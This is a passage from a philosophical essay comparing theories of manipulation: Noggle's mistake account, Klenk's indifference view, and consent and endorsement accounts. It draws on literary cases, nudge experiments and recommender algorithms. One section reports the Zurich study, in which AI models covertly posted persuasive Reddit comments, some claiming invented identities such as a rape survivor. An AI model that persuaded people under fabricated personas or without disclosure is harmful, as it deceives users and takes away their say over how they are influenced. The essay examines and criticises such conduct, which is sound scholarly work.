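Shakespeare's Iago uses two of these levers. He wants Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio. In Noggle's telling, he does this without an outright lie, by insinuating, using a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession, and calling attention to some of Othello's beliefs that Iago knows are false. Then he inflames Othello's jealousy until Othello kills Desdemona. Jealousy might be appropriate if she had been unfaithful, but Iago knows that she hasn't.

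On this definition, the same technique can be innocent or manipulative depending on which way the influencer means to move someone. Noggle's example of innocent influence is a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. The definition also separates the photograph of a diseased lung from the bank message, although both work by fear. The health officials who chose the photograph believe that smokers should be afraid, whereas the fraudster knows that the only real threat to the recipient is the fraud itself.

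### Whose standard of fault

Noggle also considered basing the ideals on objective facts or on the target's own opinion. He thought objective facts were an unpromising basis because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and because nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant.

Noggle gave two reasons for choosing the influencer's opinion as the standard. First, it makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, it gives people a rule they can follow. Influencers may not know what is true or what the target considers ideal, but they can know what they think would be ideal for the target. He saw little point in forbidding people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it.

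Jason Hanna argues for the objective version, which requires the belief, emotion or reason that the manipulator introduces to be actually faulty. Anne Barnhill's definition also leaves out the influencer's opinion. She describes manipulation as directly influencing someone so that they fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against their self-interest. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people use the word inconsistently when it comes to whether the influencer's opinion matters.

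The choice affects whether one of Barnhill's examples, which Klenk quotes, counts as manipulation. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her repeatedly over a weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. Janice cancels the trip. Barnhill regards this as a manipulative guilt trip, but by Noggle's 1996 definition it isn't manipulation, because Mike believes the guilt is appropriate.

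A defender of the objective version can say that Mike manipulated Janice if her guilt was excessive. But then someone has to determine how guilty a daughter should feel about worrying her parents. Crime statistics might show that Mike's fear is exaggerated, but they can't show how much guilt is appropriate. The objective version is easiest to apply to beliefs, which are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Applying it to emotions and desires requires the facts about how a mind should work that the sceptic says are missing.

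### Pressure as weakness of will

Pressure is a problem for both versions. A parent who buys a phone after weeks of nagging may not have acquired any false belief or misplaced emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds the case of Mark, a terrible cook who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife Carola eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, her alarm is reasonable.

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Noggle answers that pressure leads people into a different kind of mistake. Manipulative pressure works because the target chooses *akratically*, or out of weakness of will, against their own judgement of what would be best. So a manipulator can induce a mistake either by tricking someone into a faulty state of mind or by pressing them into a weak-willed choice.

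This fits one of Gorin's examples well. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and is open about wanting her to relapse. She gives in after a stressful event, her work suffers and she loses the promotion. Nobody deceived her, but she did something she presumably thought she shouldn't. Her choice was a mistake because it conflicted with her own judgement, so we can identify the mistake without consulting the influencer's standards. When Noggle extends his account to pressure, he again lets the target supply part of the standard.

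Shlomo Cohen disputes the claim that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open. One might doubt the claim because the nagged parent who buys the phone to get quiet meals could be making a sound decision, and could stand by it the next day. Carola may likewise judge correctly that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Neither acts against their own judgement. A defender of the mistake account could reply that such pressure is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but then many standard examples would no longer count as manipulation.

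Cohen also questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation. People make mistakes every day without feeling violated, but they often do feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Noggle and Cohen take up their disagreement in a pair of special issues, which De Marco and Davies describe in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. Four other philosophers are due to comment on the exchange in March 2027.

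### The sincere fanatic

Suppose a fanatic is convinced that a minority group is plotting against his country. He tells frightening stories about the group, all of which he believes, and his listeners become frightened too. A cynic who believes none of it tells the same stories to another audience for money, with the same result. By Noggle's 1996 definition, only the cynic acts manipulatively.

Noggle accepts this kind of verdict. He discusses a racist who stirs up racial fears that he thinks are justified, and says we should criticise him for his racism rather than for manipulation. The sincere racist may even be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist. When the philosopher Gillian Brock offered a sincere advertiser as a counterexample, Noggle replied that the advertiser doesn't manipulate people, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie to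 them.

The reply is reasonable if we want to know whether the speaker acted in bad faith, but it helps much less in deciding whether someone exploited the listeners' minds, since both audiences went through the same steps and ended up with the same false beliefs. Renzo reached a similar verdict about a case in which Al might mislead Bianca on purpose or by honest mistake, but Renzo was asking what Al owed her.

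Sincerity can also excuse a good deal of selective argument. On Noggle's definition, deliberately leaving out relevant information is manipulative only if the influencer considers it relevant. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a persuader who withholds an accurate fact because he fears it would mislead the listener. A fanatic sees nearly every awkward fact as misleading, so the more certain he is, the more he can hide without acting manipulatively. Similarly, a salesman who talked himself into believing his sales pitch could stop manipulating his customers without changing what he tells them.

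Noggle's definition also covers failed attempts to exploit a mind, so an act can be manipulative even when the target makes no mistake. Suppose a man urges a rival to take a medicine that he wrongly believes is useless, and it cures her. He acted manipulatively because he meant to lead her astray, like a liar who happens to tell the truth. But her belief in the medicine is correct, and she is better off.

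### An influencer with no standards

According to Noggle's *Manipulative Actions*, we can tell whether Smith acts manipulatively in making Jones angry only if we know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle admits that this is very hard to find out, and concludes that we should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame or punishment.

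Some influencers have no ideals for the people they influence. For example, an algorithm might test different notifications and page layouts and keep whichever ones hold people's attention longest. It may settle on messages that make users anxious, but it has no ideal of how anxious they should be, so it can't try to move them away from one. Under the 1996 definition, it could therefore never act manipulatively, whatever it did to its users.

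Klenk offers a definition that fits such cases better. An influencer M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S whatever reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Iago planned his scheme carefully, but he cared about Othello's reasons only as a way to make him act. Klenk originally called this "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because "careless" made people think of someone lazy.

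Klenk thinks Noggle was wrong to look for an intention to cause mistakes. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are likely to take it wants them to eat it. If they choose it for poor reasons, that is only a side effect. Similarly, fraudsters want money, and few of them deceive people for the sake of it. The argument is stronger for the cafeteria than for the fraud. The manager's plan doesn't require any pupil to make a mistake, since someone who doesn't much mind what they eat can reasonably take what is in front of them. But the sender of the bank message intends the recipient to believe a false warning as a means of getting the money, so Noggle's definition still applies to him.

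To cover machines, Klenk replaces the influencer's aim with the *function* that explains the influence. If a company makes its subscription hard to cancel, the design has the function of locking customers in, even if no one at the company intended that. YouTube's recommender selects the next video to achieve a goal such as keeping people watching. When it offers someone an extremist video, whether that person has a reason to watch it plays no part in explaining the choice, so the recommender counts as manipulative. It would still count if it offered an excellent lecture only to keep the person watching.

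The view also treats a fanatic as indifferent to people's reasons if he tests a hundred slogans and repeats whichever converts the most people, even if he believes all of them. A fanatic who sincerely tries to show people the evidence that convinced him is not indifferent, however poor that evidence is. This improves on the 1996 definition, although the view still doesn't cover the fanatic with poor evidence.

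But the indifference view covers a great deal of harmless influence. Parents often use whatever method works to get small children to do things, because the children can't yet grasp the reasons. Klenk calls this manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible, so identifying exploitation would require a further test to separate it from good parenting. Klenk also recognises the danger of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and says that the ideal of revealing reasons needs a more detailed specification. He suggests, among other things, comparing the method an influencer chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. That comparison requires some idea of which reasons the influenced person has, and philosophers disagree about that, as they do with the bypass account.

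### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and to be reckless about how to achieve it. She adds that manipulators may be unaware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes her relatives feel guilty by giving extravagant presents to those she thinks pay her too little attention. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, and that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

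Young children seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. One could deny that Joan manipulates anyone by adopting a strict requirement about intentions, but that requirement would imply that these children can't manipulate their parents either. If Baron and Manne are right, Noggle loses part of his case for using the influencer's standard, because influencers can't always tell when they are acting manipulatively.

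Machines have made the question more pressing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible answers. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, even if manipulation in the fullest sense requires intention. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. Another possibility is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

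The best answer depends partly on why we are asking. To blame someone, we need a person who intended the result or was reckless about it, and the designer is a plausible candidate. Intention seems less important for finding out whether a mind has been exploited. Dullien's definition of an exploit doesn't refer to what the attacker believes, and an input that makes the server release a secret is an exploit whether a person or a program discovered it. But if we drop intention without replacing it, we can't distinguish Al's lie to Bianca from the odd lighting that misled her by accident. Klenk's appeal to function is a sensible middle course. It separates the frightening notification, which the algorithm keeps because of its effect on people, from the lighting, whose misleading effect doesn't explain why it was there.

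### The limits of the influencer's standard

We can condemn Iago and the sender of the bank message by their own standards, without a specification of the mind. But an influencer's standards don't play the same role for a mind that a developer's intentions play for software. The developer of Dullien's server had the standing to decide what it was for, but the fraudster has no such standing over the recipient. His opinion about what she should believe matters only because it shows that he was acting in bad faith. Noggle's definition therefore gives influencers a rule against leading people into what the influencers themselves regard as mistakes. It doesn't provide a standard for the minds they influence, and it doesn't protect people from influencers whose standards are terrible or who have none.

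In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) accepts that we learn next to nothing about manipulated people from an account of manipulators. He therefore adds a separate account, on which behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. If Othello had formed the same belief because of a bad dream, the outcome would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk argues that technology can play a part in such injustices whether or not it has intentions.

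This returns the focus to the person being influenced, but it requires a theory of what people are entitled to, much as Gibert's appeal to rights does. They might be entitled, for example, to a say in how others influence them.

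## Influence without valid consent

If people are entitled to a say in how others influence them, an influencer can wrong someone whose mind works perfectly. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient who refused has wronged that patient, even if the operation succeeds. We can see this without a theory of how the patient ought to have decided. The consent account extends this idea to minds, so it needs a rule about who may do what to a mind but no description of how the mind should work. On this account, the sender of the bank message wronged the recipient, who never agreed to let a stranger frighten them with an invented deadline.

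Not every influence requires permission. A baby's crying moves its parents, and a stranger's laughter can cheer up a whole train carriage, without anyone asking first. *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on Kant's ethics, addresses a similar problem by identifying *consent-sensitive duties*, from which the other person can release us. For example, we must leave other people's property alone unless they lend it to us. Lack of consent counts against an action only if the action would breach such a duty without it. A passer-by does nothing wrong by resuscitating an unconscious jogger without consent. A defender of the consent account therefore has to say what duties people have toward one another's minds before asking whether anyone has waived them. The list could start with duties not to lie, not to threaten and not to keep pressing someone who has asked to be left alone.

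The duty to leave people alone helps the consent account explain open nagging, which the bypass and mistake accounts had trouble with. On the consent account, the nagging counts as exploitation simply because the teenager carried on after the parent said "stop asking".

### Actual, tacit and possible consent

People give *actual* consent when they agree, in words or by some other clear signal. *Tacit* consent is agreement shown by going along with something one could have objected to, as when someone sits down at a poker table and picks up the cards. Consent is *possible* when the person is in a position to agree or refuse, whatever they in fact do. (Hypothetical consent, which concerns what someone would agree to under better conditions, belongs with the endorsement account.)

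One of these kinds of consent can be present when another is absent. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein imagined a passenger who asks a cab driver to go to the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing he can't refuse. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, by Samuel Kahn, uses the case to separate two ways of asking whether consent was possible. It was possible given the passenger's plan, because the passenger would have found another cab if the driver had objected, but it was impossible given the driver's condition. The driver's apparent tacit consent was also invalid as actual consent. The passenger's plan matters for judging the passenger, but whether the driver's mind has been exploited depends on the driver's condition and what the hypnotist did to him.

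In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that even sincere consent is *opaque*, because people agree to a plan under some description, which may leave out what matters morally. She therefore rejects actual consent as the test of whether we treat people properly. The recipient of the bank message may have agreed to "secure the account" without agreeing to pay a thief, even though the same tap on the screen fits both descriptions. Someone who accepts an app's terms of service without reading them has a similar problem.

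People can consent to a single act of influence or to a kind of influence. A woman might agree to let her brother try this evening to talk her out of moving abroad. Or she might hire a running coach and accept that he will shout, flatter and exaggerate her chances for the next six months. Consent to a kind saves asking every time, and for some influences it is the only consent available, because knowing about the particular act would stop it from working. But the kind can be so broad that almost anything falls under it. If the runner agreed only to "being motivated", the coach could claim that this covers telling her that her father would be ashamed of her.

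### Why a deceived person cannot agree

Kant wrote that a man who borrows money on a false promise treats the lender merely as a means, since the lender "cannot possibly assent" to what the borrower is doing. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes "cannot" literally because the victim has no chance to choose, whether or not they would object. A thief who steals something its owner was planning to give him has still used the owner, even if the owner doesn't mind. Deception prevents assent because a person must know what is happening to assent to it, and coercion prevents it because they must also have some power over what happens.

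Korsgaard argues that even if a lender sees through a false promise and pays anyway, the transaction the borrower proposed does not take place. Suppose you promise to repay me next week, and I know that you won't but want you to have the money. If I tell you to forget the promise and take the cash, I have given you a handout. If I say nothing and pay, I am only pretending to accept your promise. Discussing the same argument elsewhere, Kahn says that I can consent to giving you the money but not to the deceit, because it stops being deceit once we arrange it between us.

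This leads to a test. You are using someone merely as a means if what you are trying to do would be impossible if they knew about it and had the power to stop you. The bank fraud fails this test. A recipient who knew that a thief had sent the text, and who could ignore it, might send him $500 out of pity, but he could not defraud them.

The test is attractive as a substitute standard because it concerns the structure of the act, so we can apply it without knowing whether loss aversion is a bias or what the recipient would want after a month's reflection. It also explains the feeling of having been operated like a machine. Korsgaard describes the liar as working out which levers to pull and treating the victim's reasoning as one link in a chain of causes.

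But Kant, as Korsgaard reads him, objects not only to lies but even to tidying up an anecdote or placing an emphasis to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. Korsgaard admits in a note that any argument needs some presentation, and that a speaker whom the listener loves or admires can hardly avoid an unfair advantage. Armstrong's well-meaning expert, who simplifies so that a listener will understand, would struggle to satisfy so strict a rule. The test works best for influence that depends on the target not knowing about it.

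Passing the test doesn't show that an influencer has done nothing wrong either. Kahn points out that servile people may knowingly agree to be used as mere tools. If someone has learned to think that their own wishes count for nothing, their consent is possible, actual and informed, but many people would still hesitate to rely on it.

### Magic, poker and surprise parties

Conjurors deceive their audiences for a living, but almost nobody thinks they exploit them. Spectators know that the performer is trying to fool them, and they can leave, yet they are still fooled. Under the possible-consent argument, whether the trick is wrong depends on how we describe it. A spectator can't agree to "making her believe the coin is in the left hand", because she wouldn't be fooled if she knew it was in the other hand. But she can agree to "doing tricks she won't be able to follow", and she has bought a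 ticket. Korsgaard makes a related point about false stories told as jokes, which do no wrong because their purpose doesn't depend on anyone believing them.

The performer can't choose the description, though, or a fraudster could describe his own work as "sending texts of a sort that people know to be wary of". The relevant description is the one the spectator accepted by coming to the theatre. It doesn't cover a conjuror who sells private consultations after the show, claiming that he really can speak to the dead.

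Poker is a clearer case because it has written rules. A player who bets heavily on a worthless hand is trying to cause a false belief in someone who can't detect the attempt, but everyone at the table has accepted bluffing and can fold or leave. Marking the cards also misleads opponents, and on the consent account it is cheating because nobody has accepted it. A test based on the opponent's mental processes would have trouble explaining why only marking the cards is cheating, since a marked deck may well disturb an opponent's thinking less than an expert bluff does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that misdirection in games and playing on the emotions in drama may not be wrong at all, which is a stronger claim than saying that the fun outweighs the wrong.

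Surprise parties are a harder case, since the guest of honour hasn't agreed to be deceived. Martin and Strudler (2012) describe a similar case in *Much Ado About Truth*. A soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, so she asks a friend to get him to the airport, and the friend makes up a story about needing help there. The husband hasn't agreed to the lie, and he couldn't have agreed to it without ruining the surprise. Yet few people would say that the friend exploited him.

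One could answer that friends tacitly permit one another an occasional kindly lie. For many friendships that is true, but we seem to be inferring the permission from our view that the lie was harmless. Nor can we rely on the husband's delight afterwards, since successful brainwashing also leaves people glad. Martin and Strudler don't appeal to his consent. They propose that deception respects a person's autonomy if three conditions hold:

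- The deceiver reasonably sees it as being for the person's sake.
- The deceiver doesn't see it as correcting some defect in the person.
- It obtains a good that the person shares in and that can't exist without deception.

The second condition excludes the doctor who misleads a patient because he thinks she is too foolish to choose well. Martin and Strudler concede that someone raised on strict Kantian principles might resent the airport trick, and that their principle would then not excuse it. So the principle depends on what this particular husband is like. The consent account can accommodate the husband if it lets knowledge of a person's character substitute for permission when the stakes are low, but that departs from the idea that people must be asked.

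### The circularity objection

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King wrote the standard study of informed consent in medicine in 1986. According to *Historical Context of the Western Bioethics Approach to Autonomy*, they looked for three things when deciding whether informed consent existed in a given era. The patient must agree on the basis of understanding the relevant information, influences that would engineer the outcome must not control the consent, and the patient must intentionally give permission. Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation makes consent invalid. This causes trouble for anyone who defines exploitative influence by the absence of valid consent:

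1. An influence exploits a person if they have not validly consented to it.
2. Consent is valid only if the person understood what they were agreeing to and nobody manipulated them into it.
3. To tell whether somebody manipulated them into it, we need to know which influences are manipulative in the objectionable sense, that is, exploitative.
4. By the first step, those are the influences to which the person has not validly consented.
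5. So to find out whether the consent was valid, we must find out whether the person validly consented to whatever produced it, which takes us back to the second step.

Suppose a timeshare salesman spends an hour offering a couple wine and compliments, then asks if he can try a hard sell. They agree. Their consent is valid if the wine and compliments did not exploit them. On the consent account, that depends on whether they validly agreed to the wine and compliments, and so on back to when they arrived.

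Faden, Beauchamp and King avoid this circularity because they explain manipulation separately from consent, as lying between persuasion and coercion. In one of their examples, a physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms with him. We can recognise the pressure without first asking whether the patient consented to it. An account becomes circular only if it tries to explain exploitation by consent alone.

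We could avoid this problem by judging the consent by a different account, such as Renzo's, on which consent is invalid if the influencer set the person's apparent reasons against their actual ones. The consent account would then rely on a view about good reasoning, which it was supposed to do without, but it would rely on that view less than the bypass account does. We would have to examine only the conversation in which the person agreed, and could then accept whatever fell within the permission. For example, a hypnotist's client can think clearly while deciding to undergo hypnosis, even if the hypnosis itself bypasses reason completely.

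Institutions avoid the circle by following a procedure. Faden, Beauchamp and King distinguish two senses of "informed consent": a person's autonomous authorisation, and whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or research body. They write that consents in the second sense "are not always autonomous acts". A clerk can check for a signature, a waiting period and a plain-language leaflet without any theory of manipulation. But a patient could sign because a relative had worn her down for weeks, so meeting the rules is useful evidence of autonomous consent but doesn't guarantee it.

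We can also require less for consent to be valid. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum argue that a person needs to understand very little to give valid consent. They separate this requirement from one about what the person asking for consent discloses, and use the distinction to explain how deceptive disclosure invalidates consent. This suits the consent account well because it moves much of the test from the mind of the person agreeing to the conduct of the person asking. But it deals mainly with information, and the timeshare couple may have fully understood what a hard sell was.

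### A base case of force and false statements

The consent account could avoid circularity by having a base case, as recursive definitions in mathematics do. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and this definition works because it separately sets the factorial of 0 to 1. The base case for consent would be that force and false statements always make it invalid. Consent is also invalid if it results from an earlier influence that needed permission and didn't have it. Since any history of dealings between two people has a beginning, we can start there and work forwards.

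The definition needs a second starting point, because asking for consent is itself an influence. If every request needed prior consent, nobody could ask for anything. So a request made without force or falsehood must be allowed without prior consent.

Given both starting points, the bank message is exploitative because it contains a false statement. The salesman's case depends on whether plying people with wine and compliments before a sale needs permission. If it does, the couple's later "yes" is invalid, because he had no permission; otherwise it stands. People may still disagree about the wine, but they can settle the question without circular reasoning.

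The base case is too narrow. The doctor who put Ms Jackson off a treatment with a true statistic used neither force nor a false statement, and the colleague who tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink did so openly. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Eric Cave raises a similar objection to the view that sex is morally unproblematic as long as no one uses force or fraud or takes advantage of someone's desperate circumstances. He argues that some seduction with none of these features is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

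We could add misleading truths to the base case, but to apply it we would then have to know what a sensible listener would take the doctor's words to suggest. That would require a small part of the description of good reasoning that the account was meant to avoid. Adding temptation would require more of that description, because we would have to say which desires a person may fairly appeal to. The narrow version, limited to false statements, is still useful because people who disagree about everything else in this subject can usually agree on whether a statement was false, and many real frauds involve a false statement.

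### Courtship and what people would accept

Sarah Buss holds that manipulated people can still act autonomously, and that an autonomous person need not reject all manipulative influence. She points out that manipulation and deception are common in human relations and are often benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People falling in love hide their eagerness, arrange meetings that look accidental and present themselves as calmer and funnier than they are, and most of us wouldn't want to live without this.

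Buss discusses a novella by Kierkegaard in which the seducer Johannes persuades Cordelia that he loves her, wins her and leaves her. Martin and Strudler accept that seduction can be good, but they think Buss is wrong about this case. They think that the deeper the factual error behind a choice, the less the choice expresses the person's autonomy, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus, for example, sailed for India on a false belief, but he knew he might be wrong. Cordelia was gambling too, but she thought Johannes had the same things at stake. She had also stopped checking what he told her because she trusted him, which in effect let him decide what she believed.

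Martin and Strudler contrast Cordelia with Beatrice and Benedick in *Much Ado About Nothing*, who insult each other, deny any interest in love and are obviously courting. Each is seducing the other, and both know the game. The consent account can describe the difference as it did in poker. Beatrice and Benedick deceive each other within a practice that both have entered, whereas Johannes deceives Cordelia about which practice she is in. Both cases also fit the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's view that the problem with manipulation lies in setting up unfair terms of social exchange.

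Shakespeare's plot also includes a deception to which Beatrice and Benedick did not consent. Their friends stage conversations for each of them to overhear, pretending that the other is dying of love. Martin and Strudler regard this deception as kind. Like the lie about the airport, it suggests that influence without consent can be innocent, at least when the deceivers want nothing for themselves.

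Buss has a good argument against anyone who thinks that autonomous people would want only rational persuasion. It is weaker against the consent account, because what people would accept differs from what they have accepted. A woman who enjoys being flirted with has not thereby agreed to let her manager flirt with her. Consent lets people refuse things they could reasonably have accepted, and someone who influences them on the grounds that "autonomous people like this sort of thing" takes that power away. But Buss's examples show that a sensible list of influences requiring permission would have to be fairly short.

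### Agreeing in advance

Some people want others to influence them later in ways they would resist at the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Suppose we add that she asked him to. "If I start to waver," she said in March, "tell me whatever you have to." In June she wavers, and he falsely tells her that her partner is seeing someone else.

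Korsgaard doubts that anyone can agree beforehand to be deceived. A patient can tell a doctor not to reveal a fatal illness, even if asked. But if the patient later asks and the doctor says all is well, the patient can't be sure that's true. A general agreement to be lied to would be odder still, because it would make the other person hard to trust on any subject.

However, someone who has agreed to be deceived can still be deceived if the deceptions are rare enough. Many companies send their staff imitation fraud emails to see who clicks. Suppose an employee has agreed to this, and one in every thousand messages she gets is an imitation. The agreement gives her almost no reason to doubt any particular message, so the next imitation may well fool her even though she consented to the practice. Korsgaard's doubt applies better to Tonya, who might remember in June what she said in March and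 stop believing anything Irving tells her about her partner.

Advance consent also raises the question of who can cancel it. Consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it, and a patient can call off an operation on the way to the theatre. If Tonya tells Irving in June to stay out of her life, he no longer has her permission, unless the point of asking him in March was that he should ignore her in June. The consent account gives us no way to decide which Tonya has the authority. We may side with the earlier one because we think she judged better and her partner is dangerous, but those reasons come from outside the account. The difficulty is greater when the influence itself changes the person's mind. A recruit who consents to a month of indoctrination, then cheerfully consents to a year of it when the month ends, has given the second consent only because of the first. Under the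 recursive definition, both would be valid, provided nobody lied.

### Whether influence survives disclosure

If influence worked only in secret, asking for consent would mean giving up the influence. Experiments on nudges, a mild form of influence, test whether secrecy is necessary. Most of them concern *defaults*, options that take effect unless the person chooses something else.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked 758 people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person wants when too ill to say. The answers already ticked on the form favoured prolonging life in one version and comfort in another. The researchers told some people about these defaults before they filled in the form. They told the rest afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices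 despite the disclosure.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested whether a default still works when people are told about it. In a laboratory experiment, 480 participants each had €10 in real money and could give some of it towards reducing carbon emissions. A control group saw no default, and the others saw a default contribution of €8. Some of those participants also read that the default might influence them, some read what it was for, and some read both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three disclosures significantly changed its effect.

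These results are encouraging for the consent account, but they cover a narrow range of influence. Bruns and other colleagues called for more diversity in the research in the subtitle of their later meta-analysis of transparent and covert nudges. Researchers also disagree about how much effect nudges have to begin with. In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated 0.04.

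Disclosure also falls short of consent. Participants who knew about the default had the knowledge that Korsgaard requires, but nobody asked whether they accepted it. If an influence works equally well on people who know about it, they may be content to go along with it or unable to resist it, and the figures would look the same either way. Loewenstein's experiment helps a little, since people who objected could easily have changed their answers. A better test would let people refuse the influence beforehand and count how many did.

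### The University of Zurich's study on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI language models, from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, without telling the users or moderators. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content.

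The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, compared three ways of producing the comments:

| Method | What the model had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The text of the post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from past posts | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |

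The draft reported a rate of about 3% for human commenters. Some of the AI comments claimed a personal history, such as being a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In their instructions to one of the models, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The invented histories count as exploitation even under the narrowest version of the consent account, because they were false. Learning that a rape survivor holds a certain view of the subject gives a reader evidence, and here that evidence was fake. These comments also count as exploitation under the mistake and bypass accounts.

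The accounts differ over the comments that argued well. A user who reads a sound argument, checks it and changes their mind has responded to reasons, so a defender of the bypass account may see nothing wrong with the influence itself. The users had also invited such influence, since the forum exists to change people's minds. But they had agreed only to the kind of influence that the forum's rules helped define. They expected other people to argue with them, and hadn't agreed to a program that might first build a profile of them. On the consent account, this makes even the honest arguments exploitative, provided that people have a duty not to conceal such things. Many places, unlike this forum, have not written that duty down.

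The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that the study would not have been feasible if they had told users about it. Under Korsgaard's test, this defense counts against them, because people can't assent to an action that depends on their ignorance. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, in which a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who deserve his money. His aim is generous, but he is still being underhand. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

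Disclosure might not have made the arguments much less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. But those participants had joined a study and were going to read the message regardless of its label. Users of r/changemyview who saw an AI label could have declined to read the comment, and many probably would have.

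## Influence the person would reject on reflection

The endorsement account judges influence by how the person would answer if they knew the facts, even if they never actually agreed or refused. The husband whose friend lied to get him to the airport would probably have agreed to the lie if anyone could have asked him without spoiling the surprise. The recipient of the bank message would have refused it on learning who had sent it. The account therefore covers people whom nobody could have asked, and it takes its standard from the person rather than from evolution, logic or the influencer.

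In outline, an influence on a person is exploitative if an idealised judge derived from that person would reject it. The judge is a better informed or more reflective version of the person. This is a schema, not yet a definition, because it leaves several choices open:

- The judge can start from the person as they were before the influence or as they are after it.
- The judge may know only who was behind the influence and how it worked, or may know every fact that bears on the person's life.
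- The judge may think for a quiet minute, argue with other people for a year, or grow wiser in ways the person would welcome.
- The judge can assess the method of influence or its result.

These choices hardly matter for the bank message, since any version of the recipient who knew about the thief would reject both the text and losing the money. They matter a great deal for Beth, the academic whose dean had her brainwashed into working harder, because she would have been appalled beforehand but is glad afterwards.

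### Learning where an attitude came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. Christman thinks her autonomy is in question if she would disavow her devotion on learning this.

His general test is whether a person would feel deeply alienated from an attitude if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. An alienated person feels bad about the attitude, experiences it as an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. She must also be able to change the traits she rejects, so an addict who sees his condition clearly but can't escape it is not autonomous. The test concerns her view of the attitude rather than its history, so she may think that her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became.

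Christman's original 1991 test was different. It had three conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993): the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it; nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance; and the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. The two tests can give different results. A boy who dreads becoming an opera lover might have resisted the taste if he had noticed it developing, yet have no wish to lose it as an adult.

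Many earlier theories required a person to identify with a desire, which can mean approving of it wholeheartedly. Christman requires only that the person not be alienated from it, because he thinks some inner conflict is inevitable and perhaps healthy. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*. But the weaker requirement seems right for an account of exploitation, since the stronger one would make everyone with mixed feelings about their job look like a victim.

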